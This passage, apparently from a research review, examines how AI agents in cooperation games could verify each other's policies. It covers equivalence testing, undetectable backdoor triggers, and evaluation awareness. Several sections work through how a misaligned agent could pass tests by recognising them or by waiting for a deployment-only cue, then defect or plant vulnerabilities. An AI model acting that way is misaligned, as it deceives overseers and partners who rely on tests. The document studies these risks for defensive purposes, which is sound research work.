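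Both kinds of agreement are hard to prove in the worst case. The standard results concern networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. An efficient algorithm can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the problem is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers. A disagreement is therefore easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows an efficient way to rule out disagreements in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) had already proved coNP-completeness for agreement within a tolerance, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for agreement on the top choice.

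Equivalence can be hard to decide even for very small networks. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) considers networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. With only three hidden units, one can choose weights that make the output nonzero only when the input splits a given list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether the network ever differs from one that always outputs zero then means deciding whether such a split exists, which is NP-hard. The problem is easier with few inputs, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves, under a standard assumption, that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

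Verification tools do succeed on some networks, and worst-case results don't show how hard typical networks are to check. Teuber and colleagues tested their tool on 306 questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and a few hundred hidden units, allowing two minutes per question. It proved agreement within a tolerance in 150 cases and found a disagreement in 153. For a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, it settled 414 of 701 questions. The largest networks in their experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. For the image networks, the proofs covered only small changes to particular images.

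*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that two networks agree on at least a given share of the inputs in a region. Partly because it does not require agreement on every input, the method could handle networks with five layers of 2,048 units, or about 23 million weights. In one test, 1% of a network was removed and 30 randomly chosen pixels of an image were allowed to vary. *SimCert* certified agreement on 99.99% of inputs for changes of up to about 0.50 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a method that covers every input certified agreement for changes of up to 0.46. If the network were an agent's policy, the remaining 0.01% could include every input on which the agent defects.

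In these experiments, the second network was always a compressed copy of the first, sometimes with a little further training. The tools track the difference between the two networks from layer to layer, and this difference stays small when the weights are nearly the same. Rival companies' networks have unrelated weights, so the tools lose this advantage. For large language models, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) and the work it builds on check whether two pieces of software carry out the same model's computation correctly, but they don't compare separately trained models.

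### Random tests

Random testing works for a network of any size and doesn't require its weights. Suppose two deterministic policies disagree on a share ε of the inputs drawn from some distribution. One random input misses the disagreement with probability 1 − ε, so *m* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. The table shows how many tests bring this probability below 5%.

| Share of inputs on which the policies disagree | Tests needed |
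|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the combination lock) | about 3.14 million |

A tester who finds no disagreement in 299 tests can say with 95% confidence that the policies disagree on less than 1% of inputs. This figure applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If some inputs are up to *K* times as common in the match as in the tests, a disagreement rate of ε in testing can become *K*ε in the match. At *K* = 100, policies that disagree on 1% of the test inputs could disagree every time in the match. And if the match uses an input that the tests hardly ever produce, passing the tests is almost no evidence of what the policy will do on it.

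In the base game, deterring a hidden defection can take far fewer tests than finding one. Suppose the match draws its input from the same distribution as the tests, and the other side defects if a test reveals a defection. A principal whose policy defects on a share ε of inputs gains ε on average if undetected. A single random test reveals the defection with probability ε, and the principal then gets at most 1 instead of 3. Its average payoff is therefore at most 3 − ε − ε², so one test is enough to make defection unprofitable, however small ε is.

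The stakes may differ between inputs, however. Suppose one input in a million multiplies all payoffs by 1,000, and a principal defects only on that input. Defecting raises its average payoff by 0.001. Each random test has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the deviation, which would reduce its payoff by about 2. It therefore takes about 500 tests to remove the incentive to defect.

Now suppose the principal knows that the coming match will use that rare input. The principal gets 4,000 instead of 3,000 if the deviation goes unnoticed, and 1,000 if a test exposes it. To remove the incentive to deviate, the tests must expose the deviation with a probability of at least one third, which takes about 405,000 random tests. The policies agree on all but one input in a million in both cases, but average agreement gives little assurance when the whole payoff depends on a single decision.

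A single test on the rare input would be enough if the tester knew which input it was and the policy didn't recognise the test.

### Policies that act at random

If a policy acts at random, it can give different answers to the same input, so two different answers don't prove that two policies differ. The tester has to compare frequencies instead. If one policy cooperates 95% of the time on some input and another 90%, a standard test needs about 430 answers from each to detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the second policy cooperates 94% of the time, the test needs about 8,100 answers from each.

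Much of the practical work on such comparisons comes from customers of language-model services who want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test of whether two collections of answers came from the same source. They count the positions at which two answers contain the same token. If both services run the same model, answers from different services should match about as often as answers from the same service. To see how large a gap can arise by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two collections and recalculates the gap each time.

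They tried the test on models they had altered, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic alone. When they replaced one model with another, the test always detected the switch, except within Meta's Llama family, where detection rates fell to around 75%.

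Tests of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 showed that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results depended on the prompts. Amazon's version of one model passed with encyclopedia passages and coding problems but failed with chat instructions.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with the same test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. When a model was replaced with a smaller version stored with fewer digits, the test detected the change less than 20% of the time. Text classifiers trained to tell the two versions apart were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider can also make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model.

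In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) calculate how many queries it takes to detect a provider that does this. They ask the model for random digits or strings, because each model's supposedly random output is skewed in its own way. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and let *q* be the probability that the substitute gives an answer the real model would hardly ever give. The probability of seeing no such answer in *m* queries is (1 − ε*q*)^*m*. At ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, 59 queries bring it below 5%. If the two models have no such answers to distinguish them, the number of queries needed grows with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

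The next table shows how many queries it took, for a typical pair of commercial models, to rank a diluted service as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time.

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 64 |
| 10% | about 32 |
| 20% | about 16 |
| 40% | about 8 |

These numbers are encouraging, but the provider in this setting picks requests at random, so every query has a chance of reaching the substitute. If a policy defects only on chosen inputs, queries on other inputs can't reveal it. Closely related models were also hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues left 54 of 272 pairs out of their main detection figure because the two models' answers overlapped too much.

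A tester can learn much more from each query by choosing it well. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses inputs for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. With five such inputs and three answers to each, the test scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the same cost, the next best method that uses only text output scored 0.61. The tie-based test often detected even a single step of further training.

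Monitoring of 53 commercial services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. An agent that passed a comparison last month may therefore be running a different policy now.

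Such sensitive tests can be too strict for cooperation. Zhang and colleagues compared providers offering the same openly published model, and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs by small differences in how the providers ran it. Agents that cooperated only with statistically identical partners would be as fragile as CliqueBot, and would defect in nearly all of these pairs. A practical test has to tolerate some difference, but one that tolerates small differences in the overall distribution of answers could easily miss a changed decision on one rare input.

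### Responses that nobody has provoked

Tit for tat and "always cooperate" differ only in how they respond to a defection, so an observer can't tell which one a player is using even after a million rounds of mutual cooperation. In a ten-round match, a deterministic policy specifies a response to each of 1,023 possible histories of the opponent's moves, and a single match shows ten of those responses.

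*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced the self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, because play never tests them there, so play can be stable even when it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

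For example, suppose two players in the repeated base game always cooperate, and each believes that the other plays grim trigger. If another round is likely enough, cooperating is the best reply to grim trigger, and neither player ever sees anything that contradicts its belief. But both beliefs are false, and either player could get 4 in every round by defecting, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium.

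Levine and Fudenberg also stated a theorem giving conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium at least has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample.

A player could find out by defecting once, but this may lower its total payoff. Against "always cooperate", the player gains an extra 1. Against tit for tat, it loses 2 over the next two rounds, after which cooperation resumes. Against grim trigger, defecting ends cooperation for good. An agent that can query a fresh copy of its opponent avoids these losses, because it can defect against the copy and watch the response. This gives querying a large advantage over watching, but only for responses that the tester thinks of provoking.

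An observer might also use the opponent's interests to predict responses that haven't been tested. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refine the equilibrium concept by having players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict responses to deviations. This helps with opponents who reconsider at every move, but a submitted program carries out its response whether or not the response still benefits its principal. The principal's payoffs are therefore a poor guide to what the program would do.

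### Triggers that no efficient tester can find

A combination lock with 20 moves can be opened with about a million tests. A designer can use cryptography to make the search infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the trainer of a model can add a hidden trigger that testers with query access cannot detect. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who found an input that sets off the trigger would in effect have forged a signature.

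*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that, if secure signatures exist, a tester with a realistic amount of computing time cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. A clean test record is therefore no evidence against a trigger, because a model with one would have produced the same record. A principal that wants to defect can use such a trigger to make the undetectable deviation that the collapse theorem requires, as long as the trigger is present in the match.

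Goldwasser and colleagues also built triggers that remain undetectable even to someone who can read the weights and the training data, though only for particular training methods and under a stronger cryptographic assumption. The 2024 paper extends this result to neural networks whose designers have scrambled them with cryptographic obfuscation.

These proofs show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them or that anyone has deployed one. Triggers planted by slipping altered examples into the training data needn't have the same protection, a distinction *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes in its title. The paper also cites 2025 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on removing triggers without detecting them. If removal worked for the policies in question, a mediator could apply it to both before the match without knowing whether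 either had a trigger.

The trigger can also reach the policy only if somebody who knows the key can influence the input in the match and the input is long enough to hold a signature. An agent that reads long messages from its opponent or from the internet meets both conditions, but a policy that receives only a short number from a mediator doesn't.

### What would settle the question

A proof about the code establishes whether two short programs behave equivalently, when somebody can find one. For finite-state machines, a complete set of tests can establish this if the tester has a reliable limit on the number of states. The limit has to come from outside the tests, for example from a mediator that runs both policies with a fixed amount of memory.

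A large network can also be easy to check if the mediator restarts it before every match and gives it only a short input. With a 16-bit similarity score, for example, there are 65,536 responses to compare. If the policy acts at random, the mediator can supply the random numbers, so the same input always gives the same output. The random numbers increase the number of inputs to check, so they must also be short.

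Networks that need rich inputs, such as agents that negotiate in ordinary language, are too complex to test exhaustively. Random tests can still support cooperation if the policies can't tell a test from the match, and if the mediator waits until the principals have submitted their policies and then draws the match input from the same source as the tests. The mediator must also keep both principals from adding anything to the input.

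If a principal can influence the input and has trained its own network, behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger. The two sides would need another kind of assurance, such as control over how the networks were trained, or they could both run the same published model. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can certify which model a service is running, though providers would have to adopt it. Cryptographic proofs could do the same without special hardware, but they require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image network. Both methods check which model an agent runs, not how it behaves, so agents that relied on them would be as strict as CliqueBot.

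## Whether a policy behaves the same when tested and when it counts

Even when both sides know exactly which model an agent runs, the model may recognise a test, cooperate in it, and then defect in the match. A simple calculation for the base game gives a first answer to how well the model must recognise tests before this benefits the agent. The calculation is an illustration and is not taken from the literature.

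Suppose the partner cooperates only if the agent cooperates in all *m* tests. A cheating agent always defects in the real match, and cooperates in a test only if it recognises it as a test, which happens with probability *p*. If these recognitions are independent, the cheater passes all the tests with probability *p*ᵐ. It gets 4 if it passes them all and 1 otherwise, so it averages 3*p*ᵐ + 1. Honest cooperation gets 3, so cheating does better only if *p*ᵐ exceeds 2/3.

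| Number of tests | Cheating pays if the agent recognises more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% of tests |
| 10 | 96% of tests |
| 100 | 99.6% of tests |

The tests are not independent if one cue gives them all away. The agent then recognises either all of them or none, so extra tests add nothing. An agent that spots such a cue 70% of the time gets an average payoff of 3.1 by cheating, whether its partner runs one test or a hundred.

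### Agents that cannot tell a test from the match

In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. An agent that forgets whether it has already faced the same choice can't tell a test from the match that counts, so it has to use one rule for both. A tester can put a program in this position by restarting it from the same state or running many copies of it, which is hard to do with a person.

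Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with a misaligned agent, meaning one whose goals conflict with the tester's. Once deployed, it gets 10 for an action the tester considers bad and 1 for the good one. The tester first simulates the agent with probability 4/5, and if the agent behaves well, simulates it a second time with the same probability. A bad action in a simulation ends the process, and the agent gets 0. If the agent chooses the good action with probability *g*, it earns on average

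(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²)(10 − 9*g*).

The first bracket is the chance of deployment, and the second is the average payoff once deployed. Their product is highest when *g* is about 0.55. Without simulations, the agent would always choose the bad action. With them, it reaches deployment only 48% of the time, and then behaves well more than half the time. If the tester always ran both simulations, the best *g* would rise to 0.74, and if it always ran nine or more, the agent would always behave well.

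In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) distinguish two effects of testing: screening, which keeps misaligned agents out, and disciplining, which improves the behaviour of those that get through.

Both effects are weaker if the agent gains nothing from good behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned coding assistant that gains only by writing insecure code. It must pass 1,000 tests before it handles 10,000 tasks. An assistant that misbehaved in a fixed 1% of tasks would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. But an assistant that chose its rate strategically would misbehave in about one task in a thousand. It would have a 37% chance of passing, and if it passed, it would plant about ten vulnerabilities. A company that initially thought misalignment was 50% likely should still consider it about 27% likely after the assistant passes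 every test.

Cooperation is easier to secure in the base game than with the coding assistant, because mutual cooperation gives the agent a payoff of 3, while the assistant gets nothing for complying. An agent that cooperates with the same probability *c* in every test and in the match has an average payoff of 3*c*ᵐ + 1 − *c*, which is highest at *c* = 1 for any number of tests.

Chen and colleagues study an agent that would rather stay undeployed than behave well. They prove that with enough tests the tester can screen out such agents almost perfectly, even if it cannot commit in advance to a deployment rule. But without that commitment, the tester loses the full benefit of disciplining. Tewolde and colleagues add that an agent tested in several kinds of situation may behave well in one because it hopes to misbehave in another.

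A tester could also let the agent remember earlier tests but randomize the number of tests. This works if the tester commits to the random procedure. Without that commitment, the scheme unravels, as cooperation does under a fixed limit on nested simulations, and testing is no better than deciding on prior beliefs alone.

### Clues to which is which

Real agents usually get some clues about whether they are in a test. Chen and colleagues prove that near-perfect screening is still possible if every clue has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test. This holds even when the clues are quite accurate and related from one test to the next. With enough tests, the agent sees every clue many times, including any clue on which it misbehaves.

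The guarantee fails if a clue appears only in deployment, such as a date that the examiner leaves out of the test. Kovařík and colleagues show that a misaligned agent may then do best to wait for the clue, no matter how many tests it faces.

In the base game, suppose a clue appears in half of all matches but never in a test. An agent that defects only when it sees the clue passes every test and averages a payoff of 3.5. If the clue also appears in 1% of tests, 19 independent tests are enough to make defecting on the clue unprofitable. A tester may therefore gain more by including in its tests everything a match might contain than by running more of the same tests.

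Some people object that no simulation could be good enough, because consciousness cannot be simulated and a conscious agent would know it was real. Kovarik and colleagues reply that this doesn't apply to the AI agents they study.

### How well language models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness in twelve language models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a test. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

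The researchers report results as AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 0.89, so it ranked about 11% of pairs wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst at 0.76. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors, so models released since then probably do better.

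Some of the apparent awareness comes from the choice of records. All the judges rated one Claude model's conversations as the most like real use, and which model wrote a record explained 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the questions also mattered, and wording that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

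An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't mean that *p* is 0.89, because a model can recognise more tests by also mistaking more real matches for tests, and a cheater has to balance missed tests against missed matches. A second illustrative calculation shows how much an agent could gain from this level of recognition in the base game. It assumes that the agent's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for tests and matches, and that its errors are independent. The agent defects only when the evidence for a real match passes a threshold, which it chooses to maximise its payoff.

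| Number of tests | Share of matches in which the agent defects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 3.39 |
| 10 | 14% | 3.07 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 3.003 |

Cheating still yields more than the honest payoff of 3 in every row, but after a hundred tests the gain is tiny and the agent almost always cooperates with its partner. The remaining gain depends on the assumed shape of the curves, which allows the agent on rare occasions to be almost certain whether it is being tested. If the tests shared a cue, the agent's errors would be correlated and extra tests would have less effect.

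Other researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models represent the difference between tests and deployment without being explicitly trained to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 200 prompts from real use and 200 from tests. In every model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7.

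Developers report similar results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real usage. Its later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 combined internal readings with a judge model's scores. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to close to the American level within months.

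### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else. The most direct evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. In this case, at least, suspicion had made the model look better behaved in the test.

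Anthropic withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes. The model had often stated that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations. For Sonnet 5, the company reported that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

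Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line cut the shortcut rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice used a single task, chosen because the effect seemed likely to show there, and calls the results very tentative.

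OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered the rate.

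The two findings may be consistent, because the line in peralice's prompt also named what the benchmark measured. If so, the important factor is whether an agent knows which behaviour the tester wants, which is usually obvious in a test of cooperation. These experiments show that behaviour can differ between tests and real use. But none of them placed an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rival, so they don't show how often an agent would cooperate in one and defect in the other.

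One response is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. In a related study, OpenAI had five models write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations and compared the rates of bad behaviour with estimates from its current traffic. Such conversations still carry traces of their origin. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, judges still scored it differently depending on which model family had written the original.

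### When the agent changes after the test

Even a perfectly realistic test is of little use if a different policy plays the match. The simplest way to change the policy is to swap the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a swap that was made openly. When Anthropic's safety filters flagged a prompt, its apps had Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead of Fable 5. The company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators who looked only at the answers could not tell which model had written them.

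Even identical weights don't guarantee the same policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share all their weights but have different safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos 5.1 allows for approved users. The card therefore states which configuration each test used. The prompt is also part of the policy, as the single added line in peralice's experiment showed.

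Memory is harder to control, because an agent that keeps notes may enter the match in a state that no tester saw. A change in behaviour can also be built in from the start. Kovařík and colleagues cite HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them months later, after a firmware update. Further training changes the weights, so the old test results come from a different policy.

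The partner therefore needs a way to confirm that the policy that was tested is the one that acts. This check must cover the weights, safeguards, prompt, any stored memory and the rule for picking an output.

### Proving which model acted

Attested hardware is one way to link the policy that was tested to the one used in the match. A processor signs a record of the software and weights it has loaded, using a key that its manufacturer installed. The partner compares the record from the match with the one from the test. It has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip.

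Cryptographic proofs work roughly as follows:

1. Before the test, the principal publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the principal cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones.
2. The principal runs the model on the tests and attaches a proof to each output, showing that the committed weights produced it from the given input.
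3. In the match, the agent's action comes with a proof of the same kind, and the partner checks it against the same commitment.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the partner learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, so many computers can prove different layers at once. The verifier also checks that each layer received what the previous one produced. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), designed for commercial model services, publishing the commitment fixes the weights, which stay hidden in every later proof. Two rival companies could therefore prove to each other, without revealing their weights, that the tested models were the ones acting.

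These proofs take a lot of computation. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to compute the commitment. A language model needs a pass for every token it writes, so at that rate the proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needed 131 seconds for the operations it covered on 512 tokens of text, also with 13 billion weights. Computing the commitment took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. Its proving time rose only about eightfold when the model became about a hundred times larger.

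This much overhead is prohibitive for an agent that negotiates at length, but perhaps not for one that plays a one-shot game. If the model reads a short description and answers with the single word "cooperate" or "defect", the partner needs a proof of only one pass through the model. Waiting a few minutes for that proof could be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

Faster methods give up some of the secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-weight model used for comparison. The faster scheme lets the verifier check the values along a path through the network, but this reveals the weights on that path.

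Proofs can also cover further training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that a developer followed a declared training procedure, in which training adds a small number of new weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Each training step took about 17 seconds to prove in the setting that needed less computation, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. The partner would then know how the policy had been changed, but would still have to test the new policy.

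A proof about the weights leaves some gaps. If the model acts at random, a principal could run it several times and submit only the output it likes, so the parties must fix the random numbers in advance. The rules of the match must also treat the proved output as the action, or the principal could override it. Even a flawless proof shows only which policy ran, so weights that cooperate in tests and defect in matches would pass every check.

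### Evidence still missing

Researchers could settle part of the question by giving the same agent several tests and counting how often it recognises all of them. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, it will recognise all of ten tests about 35% of the time. A figure close to 90% would mean that the agent recognises all the tests from the same cue, and that extra tests add almost no information. The published averages don't distinguish these cases.

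The partner cares about behaviour in real matches, so measuring recognition is not enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that internal probes and a model's own statements don't avoid this difficulty, because researchers need deployment data to check that these measures work. Zhang (2026) provides some of that data in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% and of misrepresenting success in about another 2%.

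The most informative experiment would fix an agent's weights, prompt and memory, then compare its choices in tests with its choices in real dealings where it could gain by defecting. This takes a lot of data when defections are rare. A standard comparison needs about 2,300 independent decisions of each kind to distinguish a defection rate of 1% in tests from 2% in real dealings. The experiment would also have to include high-stakes decisions, because an agent that waits for one large prize would act like an honest agent in every other decision.

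## Whether measured similarity predicts the decision at stake

Even if two agents act in matches exactly as they do in tests, a similarity score computed from the tests may measure the wrong thing. A mediator might truthfully announce that the agents gave the same answer to 90% of the questions, when all the questions were about personality or mathematics. But an agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know how much more likely its partner is to cooperate if the agent itself cooperates.

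Most of the evidence comes from Kundu and colleagues, who gave language models similarity scores before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and varied the source of the scores.

### Giving language models a score

Each model read the rules of the game and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt then said that the other agent saw the same information and that its decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, where similarity meant how alike the two reason about the same strategic problem. An earlier version said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", but the researchers dropped it because models interpreted "similar" in at least three incompatible ways.

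The experiment tested nine models at similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten samples per decision. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner 0. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The table shows how the scores changed the models' decisions.

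| Model | Response as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From full defection at 0% to full cooperation, reached at a score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

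Ten samples give only a rough rate, but Claude Haiku's drop from 70% to 0% is too large to be chance. Its written reasoning suggests why. At 80%, it sometimes calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff. At 100%, it could argue that both players reason identically and defection is the dominant action, so both will defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued this way too. Two copies of GPT 5.4 mini do choose alike every time, and they get 1 each, so even perfect similarity doesn't determine which action they share.

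The models that cooperated did so mainly out of self-interest. A judge model that classified their reasoning found individual payoff maximisation throughout and almost no concern for joint welfare. As the similarity score rose, more of the reasoning included the idea that symmetrical players will reach the same decision, up to 96%. The strongest models of 2026 are missing because the researchers chose models that were cheap enough to sample many times. Stronger models may respond more to the score, since Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues cite, linked greater capability to attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

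A model might also cooperate with a similar partner because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this explanation in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Cooperation depended on the expectation of shared reasoning, and a shared identity had an effect only because it suggested shared reasoning.

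### The number an agent would need

In the similarity equilibrium that Kundu and colleagues define, a partner follows a player's switch with probability *b*, and cooperation in the base game is stable if *b* is at least 1/3. With the payoffs in the experiment, the threshold is 50%. The researchers then raised the value of a partner's cooperation so that mutual cooperation paid 5 in one version and 10 in another, which lowered the threshold to 20% and 10%. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma nearly always cooperated once the similarity score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. The score therefore affected these three models' choices much as *b* does in the theory.

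But most models cooperated fully only when the score was somewhat above 50%. One possible reason is that the score doesn't determine what a partner does when it fails to match. Most often, the models assumed that such a partner defects, which gives the threshold of 1/2. A few assumed that it does the opposite of whatever they do. With a score of *X*, cooperating then yields 2*X* and defecting yields *X* + 3(1 − *X*), so cooperating is better only when the score is above 75%. Claude Haiku's figures of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting at a score of 80% fit this second assumption.

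The prompt's wording also affected some models' decisions. When the prompt gave the same information but stated how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemini behaved much as before, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%, and Claude Haiku always defected.

The theory predicted behaviour less well with three players. In the study's public goods game, each player can contribute one unit to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. The threshold is again 1/2, so the models should have responded as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped contributing altogether. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, which it did at scores of 60% and above.

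### Why an agreement rate is not *b*

A mediator can't observe *b* directly. It can count how often two agents give the same answer, but agents can agree often even when neither one's choice is evidence about the other's. Suppose two unrelated agents each cooperate at random 90% of the time. They both cooperate in 81% of matches and both defect in 1%, so they agree in 82%. But each is equally likely to cooperate whatever the other does, so *b* is 0.

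The correlation between the agents' choices is the part of their agreement that matters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates this part from chance agreement in models' shared mistakes, and the same formula works for cooperation. If both agents cooperate at rate *p* and their choices have correlation ρ, both cooperate with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The probability that an agent's partner cooperates is therefore higher by exactly ρ when the agent cooperates than when it defects. In the base game, ρ has to exceed 1/3.

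The next table applies the formula to pairs of agents that all agree 90% of the time.

| How often each agent cooperates | Agreement expected by chance | Correlation at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

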